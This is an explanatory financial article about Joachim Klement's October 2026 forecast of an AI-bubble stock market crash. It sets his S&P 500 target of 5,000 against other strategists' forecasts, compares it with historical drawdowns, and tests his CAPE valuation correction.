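# Joachim Klement's October 2026 forecast of an AI stock market crash

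## What Klement forecast and why

On 5 October 2026 Joachim Klement, a market strategist in London, forecast that the S&P 500 would end 2027 at 5,000. The index tracks about 500 large US companies and weights them by market value, so the largest technology companies move it most. It had last closed at 7,722.72, according to Reuters' *Panmure Liberum forecasts S&P 500 falling to 5,000* (2026), so Klement expected it to lose more than a third of its value in fifteen months. He expects the fall because he thinks the boom in spending on artificial intelligence is a bubble that will burst in 2027 or 2028.

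A few companies, which investors call hyperscalers because they run the largest cloud data centres, pay for much of that boom. Klement counts five: Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. They build partly for their own use and partly for AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the leading AI models and rent much of their computing power. Spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment is called capital expenditure, or capex. *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点* (卞, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news agency Cailian, cites an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that the hyperscalers' data-centre capex could reach $713 billion in 2026, more than twice the 2025 figure.

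The S&P 500 had gained 12.8% in 2026 by the time of Klement's forecast, Reuters reported, and it had been in a bull market (a long rise) since October 2022. Fox Business' *What is a bear market?* gives the usual threshold for a bear market, a fall of at least 20% from a recent peak. Klement's target is well beyond that threshold and about 27% below the level at which the index began 2026.

Klement has worked in investment for more than 20 years. His employer, Panmure Liberum, says he has master's degrees in mathematics from ETH Zurich and in economics from the University of Hagen. His earlier jobs include head of equity strategy at UBS Wealth Management and chief investment officer at Wellershoff & Partners, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. He also writes a newsletter on investing.

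Panmure Liberum is small compared with the Wall Street banks whose forecasts Klement disputes. Two London brokers, Panmure Gordon and Liberum, agreed in January 2024 to merge into what they said would be the largest independent investment bank in the UK. It would have 250 listed companies as clients, with an average market value of £250 million, according to Euromoney's *Panmure Liberum goes back to the future*. A bank with clients that small probably has little business to lose by offending Microsoft. It has an interest in persuading fund managers to buy British shares, and Klement and his colleague Francisca Reis advised them to do so in November. But that interest can't explain much of the October forecast, because Klement expects British shares to fall as well.

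### From 8,300 to 5,000

Klement had been criticizing AI spending for months before he forecast a 2027 crash. In the spring 2026 Financial Times article *The impossible maths of the AI boom*, he compared the boom with the dot-com boom, which ended when technology, media and telecom shares collapsed after March 2000. He wrote that US businesses invested almost $1.5 trillion in computer equipment and software in 2025, compared with $829 billion in today's money at the peak of the dot-com boom.

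Klement expected a crash "probably not in 2026, but possibly in 2027 or 2028." OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and he thought they would try to keep enthusiasm alive at least until they had done so. After that, the hype might fade. He also recalled that Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, but the bubble burst only in 2000. Greenspan was right about the exuberance, but an investor who sold when he spoke would have missed three years of the boom.

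In mid-September Klement's target for the end of 2027 was still 8,300, as 卞 reported. That was about 7% above the index's level in early October. In the note of 5 October, he cut the target by two fifths, to 5,000. He also forecast that the STOXX 600, an index of 600 European companies, would fall to 430, more than 30% below its level at the time, and that the FTSE 100, which covers the largest companies on the London stock exchange, would fall to 8,260. None of the five hyperscalers is European, so Klement expects a general bear market rather than just a shift of money from American technology into other investments.

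Klement was still forecasting a higher index in September, although he had, in his own words, "consistently warned of an AI bubble since May". The two views are compatible, because a person who thought the bubble would last into 2028 could sensibly expect the index to keep rising and stand at 8,300 at the end of 2027. On this reading, Klement already believed there was a bubble before October, and that month he concluded it would end sooner than he had thought.

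卞 attributed Klement's change of mind, which took 3,300 points off his target in three weeks, to stubborn inflation and the sharply higher cost of borrowing for AI construction. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank had both raised interest rates in September. A fall in share prices was probably not the reason, because US shares were still near record highs in early October, as 卞 noted. Klement had already objected in the spring that AI revenue cannot repay the data centres. If 卞 is right, the newest part of Klement's case depends on interest rates. That part could also reverse most easily, and he could restore a fair amount of the cut if rates came down.

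Klement explained his forecast in an interview, which 卞 summarised on 8 October. In the spring he had called a burst in 2027 or 2028 possible, but in the interview he described it as his central expectation.

Klement expects the bubble to burst in 2027 or 2028, and he expects the S&P 500 to be at 5,000 on the last trading day of 2027. The second forecast requires the bubble to burst early enough in 2027 for prices to fall by a third before the end of the year. If the crash came in the spring of 2028, he would be right about the bubble but badly wrong about the index, and clients who had acted on the target would have missed any gains before the crash.

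### The chain of reasoning

Klement made his case in pieces, some of it in the spring and some in October. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Share prices rest on the profits that companies make from the AI boom.
2. Those profits rest on what the hyperscalers spend.
3. The revenue that analysts expect the hyperscalers to earn is too small to repay that spending.
4. The hyperscalers have used up nearly all of their free cash flow, while inflation and higher interest rates are making debt dearer.
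5. So the hyperscalers cut their spending, and shares fall.

These claims are all plausible, but Klement is more confident in some than in others. Some describe the present, while others are conditional predictions.

Klement states as fact that the market rests on AI profits. In the interview he said that investors are watching only company earnings, above all those of technology companies. He thinks they will ignore any bad news from the economy or the credit markets as long as the story about AI profits holds. This explains reasonably well why shares kept rising through a year of inflation and rate increases. By his account, share prices should hold until something damages AI profits.

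He is equally sure that hyperscaler spending props up other companies. He wrote in the Financial Times that the share prices of Nvidia, which designs AI chips, the chipmakers Samsung and TSMC, and ASML, which sells chipmakers their machines, all depend on the hyperscalers' investment plans. Accounting is part of the reason. When Microsoft buys a billion dollars' worth of chips, the seller records the whole sale at once, but Microsoft spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them, as a yearly charge called depreciation. While spending is growing, this makes the combined profits of buyers and sellers look better than they will once spending levels off. If spending falls, the sellers lose revenue immediately, while the buyers keep recording depreciation on chips they already bought.

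Klement calculated that expected revenue cannot repay the spending. He took analysts' average forecasts for each hyperscaler up to 2030 and found a negative return on the new investment at every one except Amazon, even assuming that data centres cost nothing to run. He acknowledges that this result depends on the forecasts and holds if the companies "continue on the current trajectory". He names two ways that trajectory could change. AI could bring in far more revenue than analysts expect, which would invalidate his argument, or the companies could decide not to build everything they have planned, which he argues would lead to the crash.

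Bad returns alone aren't enough to predict when a boom will end, or whether it will end in a crash, because companies can keep making poor investments for a long time if they have the cash. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the step about cash and debt. Free cash flow is the cash a company takes in from its operations minus its capex. While it is positive, a company can fund its building from its own income, and outsiders have little say. Once it is gone, the company has to draw down savings, sell shares or borrow, and lenders' willingness to lend starts to matter.

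In the interview, Klement said the hyperscalers had reached this point. He said their free cash flow was basically exhausted and the cost of their debt was rising so fast that they could hardly bear it. He presented both as facts about October 2026, but the claim about debt looks overstated. Bloomberg Intelligence expects data-centre capex to grow again in 2027, though more slowly, and companies that cannot afford to borrow do not usually plan to build more. Klement was more careful in his note of 5 October, where he wrote that the end of the bull market might be closer than many investors think "if we keep seeing higher bond yields and interest rates". A bond yield is the return that investors demand for lending, so higher yields make new debt more expensive. He added that further rate increases by the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England could bring the end forward. All of this is conditional,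 so if yields fall, his argument for an early crash loses its trigger.

Every part of the last step, from more expensive debt to less building to falling shares, is a prediction. In the Financial Times, Klement suggested that the hyperscalers might cut back if lenders became harder to persuade or shareholders turned cautious. Nervous shareholders would push prices down before any company had cut anything, and the cuts would then push prices down further. He wrote that the US economy "will enter recession very quickly" if technology spending drops by even 4 to 6%. A bear market in the US, the UK and across Europe would be "likely". A repeat of the dot-com bust, with falls of 50% or more in the first year, was "a real risk".

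A person could accept everything Klement says about the present and still doubt his forecast. For example, someone might see a 50% chance of a real cut in AI spending before the end of 2027, and a 60% chance that such a cut would lower the S&P 500 by a third by then. That gives a 30% chance that the index falls to about 5,000. These invented numbers are only an illustration, but they show how someone can find each step plausible and still think the forecast is probably wrong. Klement must put the odds higher, since he made 5,000 his official target.

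He also conceded in the October note that strong earnings growth and a resilient economy continue to support shares. This is a large concession, because he thinks earnings are the only thing investors care about. He wrote that investors would find out whether this support could last from the third-quarter results that companies were about to report and from the 2027 outlooks they will publish early in the new year. In the interview he admitted that he might be too early.

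Klement advised clients to make contingency plans rather than sell, even though he expected the S&P 500 to drop by more than a third within fifteen months. He also told them to choose a tool for recognising the start of a crash. His own is the 200-day moving average, the mean closing level of the index over the last 200 trading days, which investors use as a measure of the trend. If the index fell below it, he said, they should turn fully defensive and move into food, tobacco and drug companies, whose sales hold up in bad times. *UK stocks are "best hiding place" as AI bubble nears burst* (Young, 2026) reported that the index did fall below the average in November and that he followed his own rule. The most likely reason he waited is that he trusts his view of where prices will end up more than his view of when they will start to go there. Most of his readers are fund managers, for whom selling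 a year too soon is expensive.

### How big a fall is 5,000?

News reports put the fall at either 35% or 36% because they start from different index levels. Reuters used a close of 7,722.72, from which a drop to 5,000 is 35.3%. A fall that rounds to 36% requires a starting level between about 7,750 and 7,870, so whoever calculated that figure probably used a slightly later and higher price.

Klement described the danger as the worst market crash since the global financial crisis. Checking this requires the drawdown of each earlier crash, which is the percentage fall from a peak to a later low. AARP, the American association for older people, publishes a table of drawdowns going back to 1929. Hartford Funds, an American fund company, has one that includes 2022, with figures from Ned Davis Research.

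| Period | Fall in the S&P 500 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–02, dot-com bust | 49% | 929 |
| 2007–09, financial crisis | 57% | 517 |
| 2020, pandemic | 34% | 33 |
| 2022, inflation and rate rises | 25% | 282 |
| Klement's forecast, from the last close before his note to the end of 2027 | 35% | 455 |

A fall to 5,000 would be the worst since 2008, but only by a small margin. Hartford Funds puts the 2020 fall at 33.9%, less than one and a half percentage points smaller than the one Klement forecast. A fall of that size from 7,722.72 would leave the index at about 5,103, so a target of 5,200 would have meant a smaller fall than in 2020. Klement's forecast is also much milder than the financial crisis, when the index fell 57%. The same percentage fall from 7,722.72 would take it to about 3,320.

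Klement's forecast is closest in size and pace to the first part of the dot-com bust. Ned Davis Research treats the rally of late 2001 as a break between two bear markets, and counts the first as a fall of 36.8% over 546 days, from March 2000 to September 2001. Klement's spring warning of a loss of 50% or more within a single year was much more extreme. In the dot-com bust, which he offered as the model, the S&P 500 took two and a half years from March 2000 to lose 49%.

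The comparison in the table is not quite fair to Klement, however, because the historical figures run from peak to low, while his runs from an ordinary Friday's close to a level on one day at the end of a year. Even a correct forecast of a year-end level can leave clients unprepared for a larger fall during the year. In 2022 the S&P 500 fell by 25.4% between January and October, but over the calendar year it lost nearly 20%, according to Fidelity's *Investing in a bear market 2025*. The 2020 crash does not appear in year-end figures at all, because the index was back at its old peak about five months after the low.

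If the index ends 2027 at 5,000, its low must be 5,000 or less, and the peak before it must be at least 7,722.72. So 35.3% is the smallest drawdown that fits his forecast, and the real one would almost certainly be bigger. If shares first climbed to 8,300, his old target, and then fell to 5,000, the drawdown would be 40%. If they bottomed at 4,500 in the autumn of 2027 and recovered a little by December, it would be about 42% even without a higher peak. "Worst since 2008" is only narrowly true if his year-end target is compared with the 2020 low, but it is a fairly safe description of the whole crash because the full drawdown would probably be larger.

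Klement was less specific in late November, when he spoke of "a major bear market with more than 30% drawdown risk" (Edwards, 2026, *Global stocks move upward despite shock warning from Panmure Liberum*), though his official forecast was still 5,000. A 31% fall from the October close would fit that description, but it would leave the S&P 500 at about 5,330, well above his target, and would be a smaller crash than the one in 2020.

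The index could fall to 5,000 without a catastrophic drop in either earnings or the price investors pay for them. A share price is the company's yearly earnings per share multiplied by the price-earnings ratio, or P/E, which is the number of dollars investors pay for each dollar of those earnings. The same is true of an index. If expected earnings fell by a fifth and the P/E also fell by a fifth, the index would keep 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its value and lose 36%. The two tend to fall together because investors who have just seen profits shrink are seldom willing to pay as much for each dollar of the profits that remain.

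## What other forecasters expect

Klement's S&P 500 target of 5,000 is far below what the large Wall Street banks expect. *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (Ro, 2026) lists twelve strategists' targets for the end of 2027, which range from 7,800 to 9,000. The index closed at 7,297.07 on 4 December 2026, so the most cautious of these strategists still expects a gain of about 7%, while Klement's target is 31% below that close. A few research firms expect a fall, but a smaller or later one than Klement does. Some famous investors agree with him that AI is a bubble but disagree about what to do.

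The dates of the forecasts matter because the market fell sharply while the banks were publishing them. The index set a record of 7,818.93 on 6 October, the day after Klement's note. By 20 November it had dropped 11.6%, to 6,910.39, according to Yardeni (2026) in *US MARKETS CALL*. The US government was tightening export controls on AI chips after allegations that Nvidia and other American companies had sold them to China indirectly, and investors feared that demand would drop. The index then recovered 5.6% by 4 December.

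### The case for a rise

When Klement published his note, several brokerages still expected the index to end 2026 at 8,000 or higher. Morgan Stanley had set its target of 8,000 in May, according to *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain* (Lichtenberg, 2026). To reach 8,000 from its 4 December close, the index would have to rise almost 10% in under four weeks. Yardeni cut his target from 8,400 to 7,900 in mid-September, then to 7,500 the day after the November low.

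The fall had much less effect on forecasts for 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *Major brokerages see S&P 500 index extending gains in 2027* (2026) lists targets that Reuters compiled from eleven brokerages on 1 December, which average 8,591. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Barclays and Wells Fargo had set their targets in the ten days before the low, and none had changed them. Yardeni also kept his range of 8,500 to 9,000, though by 5 December his single best estimate was 8,500. Targets from Bank of America, RBC, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Deutsche Bank, which published after the low, average 8,270, compared with 8,575 for the four banks that published earlier, but with so few banks the gap could easily be chance.

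Michael Wilson, Morgan Stanley's chief US equity strategist, had expected the S&P 500 to dip once more before the end of the year, to between 7,100 and 7,300, and advised clients to buy when it did, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley's Wilson Sets 8,700 S&P Target After One Last Dip* (2026). Two days after that podcast appeared, the index closed well below his range.

The optimists' main argument is profit growth. According to Ro, Wall Street expects profits to grow about 34% in 2026 and 16% in 2027. Share prices have risen more slowly than profits. Société Générale's strategists wrote in November that the index was up about 7% for the year while earnings had grown 35%. As a result, the P/E fell. Yardeni wrote that the forward P/E, which uses the earnings analysts expect over the next twelve months, was 16.4 on 20 November, the lowest since the 2022 bear market.

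In *US MARKET CALL*, Yardeni (2026) forecasts that the index will reach 8,500 at the end of 2027. He expects its companies to earn $475 per share in 2028 and investors to pay 18 times that amount, which gives 8,550 before rounding. At the November low, investors were paying 16.4 times expected earnings of about $421. Growth from $421 to $475 would lift the index by 13%, and the higher P/E would add another 10%. If the profit forecasts are right, the index therefore needs only a modest recovery in confidence to reach 8,500. But a low P/E based on expected earnings gives little reason to think shares are cheap to anyone who doubts those forecasts.

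Wilson reaches 8,700 in the same way, from 2028 earnings of $458 and a P/E of 19. Goldman Sachs also forecasts 8,700, but with slower growth. It expects earnings to rise 11% in 2027, after 36% in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs Sets 8,700 S&P 500 Target as 2027 Earnings Growth Slows* (2026). Goldman expects the P/E to stay at about 18, according to 陳's Taiwanese round-up of the forecasts, *華爾街喊2027美股漲 目標價一次看* (2026).

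The banks disagree less about profits than about what investors will pay for them. Bank of America expects earnings of $420 in 2027 and has the lowest target, 7,800. Société Générale expects only $400, yet its target is 8,500. Bank of America therefore expects the index to end the year at 18.6 times its 2027 earnings forecast, while Société Générale expects 21.3 times.

Interest rates explain most of Société Générale's higher figure. Its strategists attribute the falling P/E to bond yields, which rose by one percentage point in 2026, and to a stronger dollar and higher oil prices. They expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates for the last time in March 2027 and investors to pay more for shares after that. Scott Chronert of Citigroup forecasts 8,300, which also depends on the Fed's tightening peaking in the first quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Citigroup Sets 8,300 S&P 500 Target for 2027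 on Policy Timing* (2026). Tom Lee of the research firm Fundstrat expects 8,900 and also relies on a higher P/E, as the title of his *2027 OUTLOOK (Lee): The case for P/E expansion* (2026) shows. These forecasters expect the P/E to recover, whereas its fall probably led Klement to cut his target.

Profit growth in turn depends on AI, and the optimists point to revenue and the shortage of computing power. Dubravko Lakos-Bujas, a strategist at JPMorgan, thinks the market underestimates how strong the AI cycle is, because demand for computing power is still high. He even thinks the autumn's selling could prolong the boom, since many investors who had bought AI shares with borrowed money have now sold them. JPMorgan's target is 8,200. Wilson says 44% of companies in the S&P 500 now report a measurable benefit from AI, up from 32%.

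*AI Boom and Bust?*, published in June 2026 by the research firm Continuum Economics, describes a chain in which the AI labs' revenue supports demand for data centres, which in turn supports demand for chips. Anthropic's revenue had reportedly grown 500% in 2026. In Continuum's view, a brief slowdown in that growth could cause a correction in share prices, but a bust would probably require a dramatic slowdown, and there was no sign of that in June. Continuum looks at revenue growth, while Klement compares expected revenue with the cost of the data centres. Both could be right for a while, because revenue can grow very fast and still be too small relative to that cost.

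Finally, the optimists argue that the economy and most companies are in good shape. Yardeni doesn't expect a bear market "simply because we don't see an impending recession". That is a weak reason, since the 2022 bear market happened without a recession, in a year when the Fed was also raising rates.

Julian Emanuel of Evercore ISI, the research arm of an American investment bank, argued in August that the usual signs of a bull market's end were missing. The signs he listed were an imminent recession, a jump in long-term bond yields and extreme corporate debt, according to Webull's *Ray Dalio Warns AI Bubble Could Burst Like 1929, 2000* (2026). Within weeks, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 4.97%, which seemed to weaken at least the bond-yield part of his argument.

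Emanuel's figure of 9,000 is also less bullish than it sounds. *Wall Street Analyst Calls for S&P 500 Soaring to 9000* (Liverance, 2026) reports that in June it was his optimistic scenario and his main forecast was 7,750. In August he called 9,000 "attainable" within twelve months and gave investors' fear of missing out as one reason prices might overshoot. He had said in May that the rally felt like 1999. Emanuel could be right about 9,000 in the summer of 2027 without disproving Klement's claim that there is a bubble.

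Steve Chiavarone, who oversees share investments at the fund company Federated Hermes, expects 10,000, the highest of the well-known forecasts. Ma (2026) reported in *Stock market correction?* that Chiavarone would welcome a small slowdown in data-centre construction, which other people fear. He argues that it would let the companies' cash flow catch up with their spending and ease inflation, so the Fed might not have to raise rates again and the boom could last longer.

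Ro noticed some reluctance in the banks' notes, and the details support this. UBS's wealth management arm expects 8,200 but warns that the market has become more sensitive to disappointing earnings and higher rates. Deutsche Bank's share strategists expect 9,000, while its credit team advises clients to hold less debt linked to data centres than usual, according to EconoTimes' *Deutsche Bank Sees S&P 500 at 9,000 by 2027 Amid AI Investment* (2026). These two views are compatible, because a lender earns nothing extra if the boom goes well but can lose a lot if it ends. In September, Yardeni himself raised his estimate of the chance of a bearish outcome for the rest of the decade from 20% to 30%.

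Professional investors outside this group of brokerages seem slightly less optimistic. After the November fall, Reuters polled 42 strategists, analysts and fund managers, and their median forecast for the end of 2027 was 8,150, according to 中财网's *策略师预测AI驱动下标普500到2027年涨12.6%* (2026). That is over 400 points below the eleven brokerages' average but more than 3,000 points above Klement's forecast.

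### A smaller fall, or a later one

In a forecast that newspapers reported in September, James Reilly of the research firm Capital Economics expected the S&P 500 to climb to 8,250 by the end of 2026 and then fall 21%, to 6,500, by the end of 2027 (Ma, 2026, *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%*). He found that most of the warning signs he follows, such as high valuations, shrinking free cash flow and a market that a few companies dominate, were at or near the levels that came before earlier peaks. Companies were also selling a great many new shares, which in past bubbles happened months before the end rather than years.

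In November Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at Capital Economics, forecast that the index would end 2027 at 17% below its October peak. That is about 6,490, so her target is almost certainly the same 6,500 as Reilly's. His percentage was higher, at 21%, because he measured the fall from 8,250, which the index never reached. From the close on 4 December, a fall to 6,500 would be only 11%. At its November low, the index had already fallen more than two thirds of the way from its peak to that target.

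Ma (2026) set out Redwood's reasoning in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*. She accepts that AI will make the economy more productive but doubts that it can earn enough to justify the planned spending, an argument close to Klement's. She therefore expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to fall by about 10% in 2028. She thinks investors will anticipate this, so share prices will fall first. She expects technology-heavy indices to lose considerably more than the S&P 500.

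Redwood disagrees with Klement about what happens next. She expects slower growth in 2028 but "not a major downturn", because a drop in capital spending has rarely caused a recession by itself. She also argues that the hyperscalers would not stop building suddenly, because they have to replace equipment as it wears out and each fears losing a race in which the winner may take most of the market. They could also spread any cuts over several years.

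Dario Perkins, chief macro strategist at the research firm TS Lombard, expects a crash almost as large as Klement's, but later. In a report of 22 October he wrote that the boom would very probably end in early 2028, and that the S&P 500 would then fall by 30% and technology shares by 40%. He assumes that shares outside technology would lose about 20%. Technology makes up about 40% of the US market's value, so these figures give an overall fall of 28%, close to his 30%. 董 summarised the report for Chinese readers in *AI崩盘终极推演*.

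Perkins argues that much of the AI industry's revenue is money that technology companies pay one another, so it keeps rising as long as the hyperscalers keep spending. The boom would become sustainable if a growing share of the revenue came from consumers and from companies outside technology, but he sees almost no progress on this.

Perkins lists six things that could end the boom:

- revenue far below expectations
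- trouble in the credit markets
- costs that appear in the accounts only once the data centres open
- share sales by OpenAI and Anthropic that reveal their real finances
- a glut of chips
- a security disaster or tighter regulation

Perkins thinks any one of his six triggers would be enough. This makes his case more robust than Klement's, because lower interest rates would still leave the other five.

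Perkins also thinks it would take much less to start the crash. AI spending would only have to grow more slowly, not fall. He compares this with American housing before the financial crisis, when the trouble began once house prices stopped rising quickly. AI labs promise to pay data-centre operators billions of dollars, and the operators borrow against those promises. But the labs make no profit, so they can keep their promises only by raising more money, which investors provide because they expect the boom to continue.

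He expects a mild recession, about as bad as those of 1990 or 2001, because households and most companies aren't deeply in debt and the Fed has plenty of room to cut rates. He also expects European shares to do much better than American ones after an initial panic, whereas Klement expects European shares to fall nearly as far as American ones.

Perkins expects the crash late enough that nearly all the other forecasts could come true first. Suppose the S&P 500 ended 2027 at 8,591, the brokerages' average forecast, and then lost 30%. It would fall to about 6,010, but only after a year in which the banks had been right and Klement badly wrong. This is probably why Perkins advises clients not to bet against American technology shares yet. He recommends that they hold a wide mix of shares from around the world, and buy more government bonds only when the AI business shows clear signs of stress.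 Klement gives similar advice, though he expects the crash sooner.

### Investors who call it a bubble

Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, said in October that AI investment had the features of a "classic bubble" and that the market was near the point where it would start to burst, 卞 reported. In August, on a podcast described in Webull's article, he had explained that people get excited about a revolutionary technology, forget that the price matters, and borrow to buy more. They then have to sell when interest rates rise or they suddenly need cash. "Wealth is not the same as money", he said, meaning that a person can own shares worth a fortune and still be unable to pay a bill without selling some. If many people sell at once, the shares lose value.

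Dalio's account explains how a good technology can end in a crash even if AI companies' profits are real, but it gives little indication of when. Ruchir Sharma, chairman of the investment firm Rockefeller International, gave a more precise signal in September. He warned that the bubble could burst if the yield on ten-year US government bonds "decisively breaches" 5%, because AI projects would then become harder to finance. The yield was just below 5% at the time.

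Steve Eisman, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, is more concerned with how much of the market depends on AI. He estimates that companies that benefit from it make up at least 60% of the S&P 500 (Puri, 2026, *Steve Eisman Warns AI Spending Could Fall 30%*). He thinks a 30% fall in AI spending could cause a very large correction. That is three times the cut Redwood expects, so both could be right about how shares would respond to the cut each has in mind. Eisman's 60% is higher than Perkins' 40% because it includes companies outside technology, but this has only a small effect on the overall loss. If Perkins' losses of 40% and 20% applied to Eisman's split of the market, the index would fall by 32% instead of 28%.

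Mike Novogratz, who founded the crypto firm Galaxy Digital, sounds the most alarmed and gives the most bullish advice. In October he said that AI was in the biggest bubble of our lifetimes, but that investors should still take part because speculation would intensify. His advice makes some sense, since the last stretch of a bubble can be very profitable, but it works only for people who sell in time, and by definition most people who own shares at the peak do not.

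### The forecasts compared

| Forecaster | Level or fall | Date | Trigger or main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated Hermes (Chiavarone) | 10,000 | End of 2027 | A modest slowdown in building makes the boom last longer |
| Deutsche Bank | 9,000 | End of 2027 | Earnings grow 19%, and investors' demand for shares holds up |
| Evercore ISI (Emanuel) | 9,000 "attainable" | August 2027 | Fear of missing out |
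| Fundstrat (Lee) | 8,900 | End of 2027 | P/E rises |
| Goldman Sachs | 8,700 | Within 12 months of mid-November 2026 | Earnings grow 11%, P/E holds |
| Morgan Stanley (Wilson) | 8,700 | Within 12 months of mid-November 2026 | Earnings keep growing; the Fed is the main risk |
| Yardeni | 8,500 | End of 2027 | No recession |
| Société Générale | 8,500 | End of 2027 | Last Fed increase in March 2027 |
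| Citigroup (Chronert) | 8,300 | End of 2027 | Fed tightening peaks early in 2027 |
| JPMorgan (Lakos-Bujas) | 8,200 | End of 2027 | Demand for computing power stays strong |
| Bank of America | 7,800 | End of 2027 | Earnings grow, but new share sales and doubts about AI weigh on prices |
| Capital Economics (Redwood, Reilly) | About 6,500 | End of 2027 | Investors foresee a fall in AI investment in 2028 |
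| TS Lombard (Perkins) | 30% fall | Early 2028 | AI spending grows more slowly |
| Klement | 5,000 | End of 2027 | Dearer debt makes the hyperscalers cut spending |
| Sharma | Bubble bursts, no level | No date | Ten-year yield clearly above 5% |
| Eisman | Very large correction | No date | AI spending falls 30% |
| Dalio | Bubble bursts, no level | Soon | Higher rates or a need for cash force people to sell |
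| Novogratz | Further rise, then a burst | No date | Speculation runs its course |

Nearly all of these forecasters agree that growth in AI spending will slow and that the market depends on AI. Their most important disagreement is about what a slowdown would do. Ro found that strategists generally expect AI capex to keep growing in 2027, but at a slower pace. Most of the banks think this is compatible with a good year, and Chiavarone thinks that even a small cut would help. Perkins thinks that slower growth, which the banks also expect, would be enough to cause a crash.

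They also disagree about profits. Continuum thought an AI bust would bring the forward P/E down to between 16 and 18, and it was already in that range at the November low. At that P/E, the index would be at Capital Economics' target of 6,500 if investors expected earnings of about $360 to $405 per share. Wilson expects $369 for 2026, so profits would have to do little more than stop growing. For the index to be at Klement's 5,000, expected earnings would have to be about $280 to $310, which is 15% to 25% below Wilson's 2026 figure. A lower P/E would reduce the necessary fall in profits, but Klement's forecast would still require something much worse than a disappointing year.

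Even the pessimists disagree about the effect on the wider economy. Klement thinks a 4 to 6% drop in technology spending would quickly cause a recession, while Redwood expects AI investment to fall by 10% without one. They aren't measuring exactly the same spending, but that doesn't explain a gap this wide.

Interest rates will provide the earliest evidence of which forecasts are right. Société Générale's and Citigroup's forecasts depend on the Fed finishing its rate increases by about March. Further increases after that would support Klement's case for an early crash. The Fed's next decision is due on 9 December. Yardeni has a target of 8,500 but thinks the Fed needs to raise rates a couple more times.

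## Are share prices and profits both too high?

Klement thinks investors are paying too much for each dollar of profit and that profits are far above normal. If both returned to normal, their effects on share prices would multiply. He has good evidence that prices are high compared with past profits. Profits are unusually high too, but probably by much less than he claims.

Klement's main measure is CAPE, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, which the economist Robert Shiller developed. An ordinary P/E uses one year's earnings, so shares can look cheap at the top of a boom, when profits are at their highest, and expensive in a recession, when profits have collapsed. To calculate CAPE, an analyst converts the index's earnings per share for each of the past ten years into today's dollars, averages them, and divides the current index level by that average. If the index stands at 7,500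 and the average is $183, the CAPE is 41.

### The July note

The CAPE was 41 in July 2026, when Klement and Reis compared the market with those of 1929 and 2000. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, quotes their passage, which the journalist Bryce Elder quoted first. They measured, in standard deviations, how far CAPE and earnings were from their trends. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a series from its trend. If a series followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, it would be more than two standard deviations above trend only about 2% of the time.

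| | CAPE | CAPE's distance above trend | Earnings' distance above trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 32.6 | 1.8 | Less than 1 |
| 2000 | 44.2 | 3.3 | Less than 1 |
| July 2026 | 41.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| July 2026, corrected for high earnings | 67.6 | 4.6 | |

Klement and Reis got the 67.6 in the last row by correcting for what they call an earnings bubble, because a price-to-earnings ratio looks too low when earnings are temporarily too high. They described the market as "a valuation bubble at a time when earnings are in a bubble themselves". They calculated that a reading this extreme would occur once every 43,432 years if valuations followed a normal distribution, but told readers not to take this literally because valuations don't.

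### Testing the correction

Klement and Reis assume that normal earnings are about 61% of the earnings they used (41.0 / 67.6 = 0.61), so they think earnings are about 65% above trend.

If the 65% refers to the latest year's earnings, the correction is far too big, because CAPE already averages ten years of earnings. Suppose profits matched their trend for nine years and then came in 65% above it. The ten-year average would be only about 6.5% too high, and the corrected CAPE would be 43.7. A rougher check gives nearly the same answer. In *Waiter, there's a P in my E* (2026), Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Acadian, put the S&P 500's P/E on the past year's earnings at about 27. If those earnings are 65% above trend, investors are paying 27 × 1.65, or about 45 times normal earnings. Both results are alarmingly close to the 44.2 of 2000, but far below 67.6.

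If Klement and Reis mean the ten-year average, the arithmetic works, but profits would have had to average 65% above trend for a decade, including the pandemic year of 2020. A gap lasting that long more likely means that the trend line is too low than that profits are too high.

The position of the line depends heavily on the years used to draw it. If profit growth has sped up, a line through a century of earnings gives a lower normal level than a line through the last thirty years. Other long-run gauges of value are just as sensitive to method. Advisor Perspectives (2026), a website for financial advisers, follows four of them, and on October data they put the S&P 500 between 120% and 213% above fair value. With the index at about 7,700, fair value would be between 2,460 and 3,500. A forecast for 2027 based on these gauges would be lower than Klement's.

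In December 2025 the data company FactSet estimated that S&P 500 companies would keep 13.9% of their 2026 revenue as profit, compared with a ten-year average of 11.0%. If revenue stayed the same, a return to 11.0% would cut profits by 21%. The July correction cuts them by 39%, which would require margins to fall to about 8.5%. Even a full return to the ten-year average would therefore justify only about half of the correction.

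Profit margins may not return to their old normal level. Chip designers and software companies keep more of each dollar of revenue than retailers or carmakers do, so the index's normal margin rises as they become a larger part of it. On a chart, this lasting rise looks just like an earnings bubble. Klement's best answer is that some of the rise may not last, because Nvidia's profits depend on the hyperscalers' spending. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026) for the quarter to April reports operating income of $53.5 billion, up from $21.6 billion a year earlier. If the hyperscalers stop building, a good part of that disappears. The July correction is therefore partly circular as evidence for a crash, because profits are much further above normal if the boom ends than if it continues.

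Accounting can also make profits look too low. The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026) summarises a paper by Dino Palazzo of the Federal Reserve Board, who argues that CAPE has given false warnings since the 1990s because of how companies report earnings. They must deduct research spending from profit immediately, even when the benefits last for years, and they sometimes take large one-off write-downs. Both lower reported earnings and so raise CAPE. Palazzo finds that CAPE predicts long-term returns well again once these distortions are removed. His objection applies to the uncorrected 41.0 as well as the 67.6, since technology companies do a lot of research.

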